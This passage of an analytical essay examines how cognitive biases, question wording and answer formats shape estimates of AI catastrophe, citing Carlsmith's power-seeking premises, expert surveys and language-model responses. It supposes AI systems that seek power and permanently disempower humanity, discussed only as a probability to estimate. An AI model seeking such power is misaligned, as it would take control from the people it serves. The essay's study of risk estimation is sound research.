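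GiveWell is growing quickly too. Its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. The total for 2026 may approach or exceed $1 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI work is 40 trillion times as effective as buying bed nets, so a funder who fully accepted that estimate would not buy nets at all.

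Growth in spending also affects the ranking of AI safety. When Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety extremely neglected in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that made it a key focus, and was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They described neglectedness as crucial to their argument, and were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10 per cent of its income on the best long-term projects.

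## Which biases would raise an estimate of catastrophe, and which would lower it?

The priority of AI safety depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, especially for someone who counts only people alive today. People can't calculate this probability from past cases, so they have to rely on judgment, and known biases could make their estimates too low or too high.

### Disasters that nobody remembers

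Availability is Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that people underestimate the risk of extinction. He argues that they prepare for what they remember, like the flood-plain residents in Robert Kates's research. He adds that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring its price far below the losses it would cover on average. But a homeowner who thinks a flood is quite likely may still refuse insurance because she is short of money or expects the government to help.

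What people hear also affects what comes to mind. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, point out that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI more dangerous than it is. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, even when it contradicts what a person already knew, so repeated headlines about extinction could raise estimates, and repeated advertisements about safe products could lower them. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test such effects on judgements about AI but report no results of their own. Availability probably lowers the estimates of people who have never thought about extinction, but more likely raises those of people who read about AI risk every day.

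### What survivors can observe

The historical record can lead even a perfect reasoner to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a disaster strikes 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets and kills everyone on 450 of them. Historians would remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those planets would have the disaster in their records. Historians who pooled their records would estimate its frequency at 9 per cent, when the true figure was 50 per cent. A disaster that always killed everyone would not appear in any surviving record, however common it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this selection effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

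The remedy is to look for evidence that would exist whether or not anyone survived. Craters on the Moon, for example, show how often large asteroids pass through this part of the solar system. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

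The anthropic shadow matters most for natural hazards that humanity has long faced. It gives little reason to raise an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI, because humanity has hardly any history with advanced AI for survivorship bias to distort.

### Developers' confidence in their own work

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that could lead developers to misjudge their own systems. He published it some years later as *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*. Because many psychological findings had failed to replicate, he tried to choose ones that had held up.

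One bias is the illusion of control, in which people expect more personal success than the odds justify. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while those who could not choose wanted $1.96. Critch cites a review of 53 experiments on the effect. He worries that a team could fail to notice that it has built an AI nobody can stop, because its members assume they are in charge of it.

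Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan. A team that had spent years on a powerful system might press on even if it proved hard to make safe. Critch cites research showing that software teams are prone to this, and software projects are closer to AI development than lottery tickets are. The related sunk-cost effect replicated in the 2014 project, but it was small. Critch also lists mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, which could make developers trust a system just because they have worked with it for a long time.

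Optimism bias is harder to apply. In most of the research, people say that they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, divorce or crash a car. Some of them are right. If 10 people in 100 have a 55 per cent risk of some illness and the rest have a 5 per cent risk, the average is 10 per cent, and 90 people can correctly say that their risk is below average. Also, nobody can be at lower risk of human extinction than their neighbours. Critch suggests that developers may instead think their own AI systems are safer than other people's. A developer who believed this could give a high estimate of the total risk from AI and still build the system, confident that any disaster would come from someone else's.

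These biases all push developers' estimates down, and developers decide what to release. But apart from the work on software teams, the evidence comes from people in quite different situations.

### Dread and detail

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the same laypeople thought that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, because they feared a disastrous year rather than an average one. Slovic found that people rate a hazard as riskier when they dread it, and they associate dread with risks that are involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

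An AI catastrophe would have all of these features. But the nuclear results show that people can call something very risky without thinking it often kills anyone, so dread may raise their demand for protection more than their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore its likelihood. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

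| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

A person who felt this way about extinction would support expensive precautions against even a minute risk. She might also see little point in reducing the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, since the outcome she fears would still be possible. Most people don't seem to feel this way. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American said extinction would deserve top priority only if its probability this century were at least 30 per cent.

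Describing a risk in more detail can make people pay more for insurance that covers less. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. Those offered terrorism insurance for the flight home would pay an average of $17.19, compared with $13.90 for those offered it for both flights and $7.44 for those offered it for the entire trip, although the last policy covered everything in the other two. A vivid account of how AI kills everyone could similarly raise people's estimates of that risk.

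A detailed reassurance could also lower an estimate of catastrophe. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says that a technology is safe because a United Nations commission will develop it first, prevent its spread, and keep control until a perfect defence exists. Each step makes the story easier to picture, but the plan fails if any step fails.

### Unpacking doom and unpacking survival

A story with many details describes one way for something to happen. Listing several different ways can also make it seem likelier. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Someone comparing a hypothesis H with its alternative A judges

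P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. "Death from an accident" brings some evidence to mind. "Death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event but usually brings more. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. Their experiments confirmed that unpacking H raises its judged probability and that unpacking A lowers it.

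In the table, the numbers are invented, and unpacking a description doubles its support.

| What the person reads | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophe" or "survival" | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A list of catastrophes, or "survival" | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| "Catastrophe", or a list of ways to survive | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Both lists | 2 | 18 | 10% |

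The effect also occurs in people who aren't typical laboratory subjects. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced auditors from large accounting firms more than doubled the likelihood they gave to a hypothesis about a client when researchers split it into four that were together equivalent. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon emissions from travel, and calls the effect robust. The effect applies to good outcomes too. People think a patient is more likely to survive when they read a list of ways that could happen.

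Writers on AI break both good and bad outcomes into specific possibilities. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) mentions shorter working weeks, universal basic income and new forms of democratic participation as possible benefits of AI. It then has the reader imagine that the transition to human-level AI has gone very badly and consider which scenarios could have led there. A reader who stopped after the benefits would probably estimate a lower chance of catastrophe than one who read only the scenarios.

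When unpacking a risk into specific causes raises someone's estimate, the higher estimate may be more accurate. People who see an incomplete list of reasons why a car might not start tend to underestimate how much it leaves out. If someone's estimate of extinction left out engineered pandemics because she hadn't thought of them, reminding her of them corrects a mistake. Support theory predicts that her estimate will rise, but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

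Unpacking an event into examples can even lower estimates of its probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples didn't change people's estimates, while listing unusual ones lowered them. A list of strange ways for AI to destroy humanity might therefore make the danger seem less likely, because readers would judge "AI catastrophe" by the odd cases listed.

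Attaching a number to each cause can also lower an estimate. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58 per cent. Participants rated its likelihood on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 when only one kind of flea carried the infection. It rose to 61 when the researchers named seven kinds, but fell to 48 when they also gave each flea's share of the 58 per cent. In another experiment, people read that one protein caused a side effect in 70 per cent of patients. They thought the side effect less likely if they also read that a second protein caused it in 0.001 per cent, even though the second protein raised the true risk.

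Karmarkar and Kupor measured impressions of a risk whose size people already knew, so their results may not apply to people estimating an unknown risk. The results do suggest that readers will react differently to a list of possible disasters if it includes probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Many estimates of AI risk come from an argument in stages. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful skills such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

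The table shows his figures from April 2021, the same figures lowered or raised by ten percentage points (capped at 100), and the medians from a group of superforecasters in 2023. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments of short-range questions.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
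| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% | 40% |
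| **All six (the product)** | **5%** | **1.6%** | **13%** | **0.2%** |

Nobody can tell by introspection whether a premise deserves 40 or 50 per cent, yet ten-point errors in the same direction on six premises can multiply the final estimate by two and a half or divide it by three. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his results ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

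Carlsmith's figures are now out of date, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Progress in AI since then most directly affects the first two premises. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the product would be 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. But the other figures might well change too, because he allowed for up to 50 years of progress on safety.

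### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky argued that this way of estimating tends to give answers that are much too low. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

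Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of an event's stages can give too low an estimate because people make three errors. They don't update their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. For example, ten stages at 80 per cent each give an overall probability of only 11 per cent.

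An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a disaster requires three safety failures, and the world is equally likely to be careless, with an 80 per cent chance of each failure, or careful, with a 20 per cent chance of each. Each failure then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 per cent. But the correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26 per cent. A first failure is evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of the second to 68 per cent, and a second failure raises the chance of the third to 76 per cent.

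Trump's success does not show that 2 per cent was unreasonable, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low figure might not have been crazy. One surprising result is also weak evidence of how often the method fails, since people remember the staged forecasts that went badly wrong and forget the rest. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and he wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter defended part of the criticism, noting that Kaufman had about 30 stages. If the first ones went surprisingly well, the commenter argued, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at most of the later stages, and few people could make all those adjustments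 correctly.

Carlsmith answered the objection in his report. He agreed that people may adjust too little for the assumption that earlier premises are true, and that adding premises may lower the total. But he argued that using few premises can make it hard to see how many things have to happen, that some outcomes do require many, and that biases in one method don't show that another is better. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. He also wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe and made the numbers match. He did not think this removed much bias, because he was already used to the original six premises.

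He accepted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, since systems that fell short of his definition might also seek power, for instance. His product was therefore a lower bound, and he thought the other cases involving power-seeking AI would add a percentage point or two.

The superforecasters provide a better test because they also estimated the overall chance directly. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they put the chance of all six premises being true at 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for each premise. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this gap, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because multiplying medians from different people need not give the median of their individual products. The gap also doesn't show that 1 per cent is more accurate than 0.2 per cent.

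### Several routes to disaster

Some people think a staged argument for catastrophe starts from the wrong end. If there are many routes to disaster, the total is one minus the chance of avoiding them all. Five independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

People tend to underestimate the probability of an outcome that any one of several events could cause, so Roy-Stang and Davies think people are likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

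But routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent. If all five disasters would happen only in a world where governments failed to regulate AI, they may tend to happen together or not at all. In the extreme case, where any one of them brings the other four with it, the chance of catastrophe is still 5 per cent. Ignoring this dependence can make this kind of estimate too high, just as it makes a staged estimate too low.

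People's preference for moderate numbers can also raise an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slight errors can add up when someone lists many alternatives. Suppose there are 20 independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.1 per cent, but the forecaster feels silly writing anything below 1 per cent. If she gives each route 1 per cent, she will arrive at a total of about 18 per cent instead of the true total of about 2 per cent.

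The chance of survival can also be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. If reaching that state takes five achievements, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of success is 33 per cent and the chance of failure is 67 per cent. Anyone who distrusts Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate of catastrophe because it comes from multiplying six moderate probabilities should be equally suspicious of this 67 per cent.

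### Adding the biases together

A list of biases can't settle whether estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low overall. Its length is weak evidence, since researchers have named more than 200 biases, some of them several times, and the people who compile lists choose what to include. Critch concentrated on biases that would hide danger because he didn't think exaggerated fears were holding back AI development. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* collects biases that would exaggerate it. For example, people readily write 10 to some large power for the number of future lives, but a probability with 30 zeros after the decimal point looks absurd to them, so they may choose one that is far too large. The same essay suggests that AI safety work has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being effective. Reluctance to write zeros is a poor reason to reject such a number, but nobody has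 evidence strong enough to support it.

The sizes of the biases matter more than their number. Suppose someone free of bias would put the risk at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. If unfamiliarity divides a person's odds by three and vivid stories double them, she will say about 3 per cent. If unfamiliarity only halves the odds and stories triple them, she will say about 7 per cent. No experiment has measured either effect on judgements of extinction, and both probably differ between a developer, a safety researcher and a person surveyed in the street.

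Even a known bias in the method may explain only a small part of a disagreement. Carlsmith had put the risk at 5 per cent, while Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares put it at 77 per cent or more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares wrote that his own figure was probably a little too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But he thought the gap was too large for the fallacy to explain most of it, and he went on to discuss other disagreements with Carlsmith, such as how soon human-level AI would arrive.

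## How much do estimates of AI risk depend on how people are asked?

Carlsmith and Soares both gave their estimates of AI risk as percentages, as nearly everyone does. A survey accompanying a 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that using percentages could matter far more than the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity. The organisers also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median answers of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

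A follow-up survey gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

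The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. For someone who counts only people alive today, the first figure would justify enormous spending on AI safety and the second would justify almost none.

The follow-up changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples that came before it:

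| Median for extinction caused by AI | No examples | Examples, some of them very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | no data |
| Answer as "1 in X" | no data | 1 in 30 million |

The format alone might explain the drop. People mostly see percentages in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and see odds when they hear about lotteries. To many people, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction sounds low but the equivalent 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high. Someone who only wants to express "possible, but very unlikely" may therefore answer 1 or 2 per cent when asked for a percentage, and 1 in several million when asked for odds.

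The examples might also explain it. They could have acted as anchors, or people who learned how rare lightning deaths are may have realised that 1 per cent is a large probability. Researchers could separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format by testing the two missing combinations. They could ask for a percentage after telling people that the lifetime risk from lightning is 0.0003 per cent, and ask for odds after giving examples no rarer than rolling a six.

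The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, even though people had more help. If humanity faced a 1 in 15 million risk of extinction every 78 years, it would last more than a billion years on average, over twice as long as the nautilus family has survived so far. That seems implausible for a species with nuclear weapons. The higher figures could be about right, but there is no sign that the graduates who wrote 5 per cent had considered 0.5 per cent and rejected it.

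The median estimate for AI was a similar share of the median for all extinction in both surveys: 40 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. These rough ratios suggest that people had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other threats, but almost no sense of how large any of the threats is. That could be enough to rank AI against pandemics, but a donor would need the absolute risk to rank it against bed nets.

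The organisers did not repeat the experiment with the tournament's own participants. When asked in percentages, AI specialists had given a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters 0.38 per cent. One of the institute's staff guessed that the format would affect them less, because most specialists already had a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still lower the specialists' median from 3 per cent to 1 in 20,000.

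*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments on weather forecasts in which it made only a small difference whether forecasts were given as probabilities or frequencies. But people in those experiments were reading someone else's forecast, and producing a number for an event with no precedent is harder. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament's organisers listed better ways to elicit low probabilities as one of five topics for further research.

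### The survey of AI researchers

The 5 per cent figure often cited in debates about AI comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They received 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of the working addresses. Nearly all respondents estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes in general, and randomly assigned groups each answered one of three questions about extinction.

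| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad (extinction, for example), assuming that machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

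Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet researchers gave it higher estimates in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. As with the forecasts about Poland in Istanbul, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer was wrong.

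The question about extremely bad outcomes had the lowest mean, even though researchers were told to assume that highly capable AI would exist. They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Support theory predicts a lower figure with this format, because the list reminds people of several ways things could turn out well. Some researchers may also have thought that losing power to machines would not be extremely bad.

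Questions about dates produced larger effects. Researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, which is puzzling because an occupation is largely a set of tasks. Some researchers may have been thinking of when employers would actually use the machines. Answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Those who named the year in which the chance of human-level performance at all tasks would reach 50 per cent gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, while those who gave the chance for particular years implied a wait of 34.

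Wording did affect experts' estimates of extinction in this survey, but by a factor of about two, not hundreds of thousands. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey the organisation ran, treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. The medians do show that the result holds when the wording changes, but all four questions asked for percentages, so they can't show what the same researchers would have answered if asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

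The choice between the median and the mean affects the estimate more than most differences in wording do. A reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, which was 16.2 per cent for the general question. The median would stay at 5 per cent even if the most worried tenth of researchers raised their answers from 30 to 90 per cent. But careless answers about small probabilities tend to be too high and distort the mean far more than the median.

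Critics have focused on who answered the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked it to effective altruism's growing focus on AI, and Open Philanthropy did fund it. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave a higher median estimate, 10 per cent, so more answers from them would probably have raised the overall figure.

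Researchers who had thought about the social effects of very advanced AI only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is the best reply to the objection that worried volunteers created the result, and it is good evidence, because these researchers had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm. It also means that many of the answers came from people without a settled view. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. If respondents like these made up a number on the spot, they may have been in much the same position as the college graduates.

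Grace and colleagues doubt that giving researchers examples of rare events would radically lower their estimates, because those who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, with a median of 9 per cent. This is weak evidence because, as Grace and colleagues note elsewhere, worry may lead people to think more about AI. Thinking about AI also doesn't give people practice in distinguishing a 1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent chance.

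### Panels and audiences

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts in late 2025. They found participants through a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, colleagues' nominations, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database and nominations, 163 completed the survey. They warn that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only risks in their own specialities.

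For each of 24 risks, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave 21.5 per cent to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if no one took further precautions, and at least 10 per cent to catastrophic harm for 18 of the 24 risks. These figures don't show that these experts are far more pessimistic than the AI researchers, because "catastrophic" here began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people.

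The method may also have raised the figures. A participant who had no idea how bad the harm would be and spread the points evenly would have put 20 per cent on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also caution against combining the 18 risks into one high probability, because the catastrophes are unlikely to be independent.

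People can also misread a result after the survey is over. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a newer expert panel in *Introducing LEAP*. A report from that panel presented 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A panellist could expect 23 per cent to choose it and still be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out in November 2025.

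The table compares four groups that estimated something close to extinction.

| Group | How its members came to answer | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Joined a tournament that lasted several months | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Had published at one of six venues; 15% responded | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no date | 5% |
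| People at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | 59 attendees let the organisers publish their answers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Chose to attend | A version of the question that AI researchers answered | between 40% and 60% |

The estimates are highest among people who came because the subject interested them, but their interest can't be the whole explanation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the Harvard answers, lists other differences from the researcher survey. The organisers had added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded", people chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researcher survey.

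Disagreement about AI risk can look much smaller when the question covers more outcomes and a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried participants differed by about 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe. When the question covered the next thousand years and also counted major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried participants' was 40 per cent.

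Individual estimates often circulate without such details. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams and saw a 50 per cent chance of such action would put the overall risk at 35 per cent, plus half the risk they thought would remain if action were taken.

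### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the researcher survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, while the researchers' ran from 0 to 70. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread, but by far too little to explain the difference.

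This looks like a consensus, but 241 estimates are worth much less than 241 independent ones if they share their errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the researcher survey and articles about it, and they use similar methods to shape how the models respond. Kauk found references to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, and thinks that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

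The prompt may have contributed too. Kauk used the survey's wording for the question, but also described four ways AI could cause a disaster, with examples, and asked the model to pick the most likely. The prompt listed no ways humanity might avoid one. If language models respond to such lists as people do, this would raise their estimates. Kauk used a single English prompt, so we can't tell from the study how much the wording mattered.

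More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model among the cheapest gave 7.0 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent among the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger better, or they may reproduce more faithfully what worried experts have written. It could help to withhold published estimates from a model's training and see whether its answer changes, as Kauk suggests.

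### When estimates copy estimates

People who estimate AI risk have usually seen someone else's number first. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier forecasts, of which four were 5 per cent and the others were 10 per cent, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 per cent. One participant, who had put the risk at 22 per cent, suspected that others treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures of around 10 per cent as the extreme view and did not want to exceed them. The superforecasters saw the same list and their median was 0.38 per cent, so it did not determine everyone's answer. But no comparison group saw a different list, so nobody can tell how much it affected participants' estimates.

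A published estimate could influence the results of several later surveys. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who had seen no estimates would put a risk at 1 per cent, but that each survey's respondents answer halfway between 1 per cent and the last published figure. If the first published figure is 5 per cent, the next three surveys will give 3, 2 and 1.5 per cent. Readers could take all three as confirmation that the risk is above 1 per cent, although the excess comes entirely from the first figure. A language model can also learn a published figure and repeat it to someone who later answers a survey.

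A person who knows little about AI can reasonably move their estimate towards a published one. A survey of AI researchers may carry some information about AI, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune carried none about the United Nations. But it is a mistake to then count that person's answer as new evidence alongside the survey, because the answer came from the survey.

### Better ways to ask

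A good survey states the outcome, the date and any conditions in each question, and tests the answer format as well as the wording. Researchers could randomly assign AI specialists to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. They could also collect each person's estimate before showing anyone else's, and record which published figures the person already knew. The Delphi study used one of these methods, since its participants gave their first ratings before they saw the panel's.

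An interviewer can also restate each answer in another format and let the person reconsider. If someone says 2 per cent, the interviewer can point out that this is 1 in 50, or about 6,000 times the lifetime risk of dying from lightning. An answer of 1 in 30 million could be described as a third of the chance that a random newborn becomes president. Either person might change their number, and an answer that stayed the same in both formats would be more trustworthy than the graduates' answers.

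Another approach divides the risk into steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review methods that engineers developed for nuclear power. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single failure and works forward. A Bayesian network, a later method, records how the probability of each step depends on the others, so it can account for carelessness that makes failure more likely at several steps. But the nuclear methods rely on engineers being able to list the possible failures in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI. Experts also have to supply many of the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues point out that well-calibrated ones are difficult to get.

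Rewards for accuracy help little when the probability is tiny. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 if the event does not happen. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecaster who gave 2 per cent will score 0.0004 and one who gave 1 in 30 million will score almost exactly 0. Hardly anyone would work harder for that difference, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk.

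Researchers can still test the effect of the answer format on rare events with good records. They could ask people to estimate the yearly risk of dying in a plane crash or from a bee sting, in percentages and in odds, and see which answers are closer to the recorded rates. This would show whether people overestimate small probabilities when using percentages or underestimate them when using odds, but it would not test how well anyone understands AI.

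For AI, researchers can look for earlier events that would change the estimate. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute worked with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to test "conditional trees", a way of finding shorter-range questions that bear on the long-run risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10 per cent if some warning sign appears by 2030 and at 1 per cent if it does not. If she gives the sign a 20 per cent chance, her overall estimate should be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 per cent. In 2030 she can check whether the sign appeared, even though nobody can check the overall estimate.

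## Does forecasting skill show whose estimates to trust?

We can't check estimates of extinction risk, but the people who give them often make other forecasts that we can check within a few years. If the most accurate forecasters tended to agree about extinction risk, that would be a reason to prefer their estimates. We can look for this pattern in the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists.

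### The tournament of 2022

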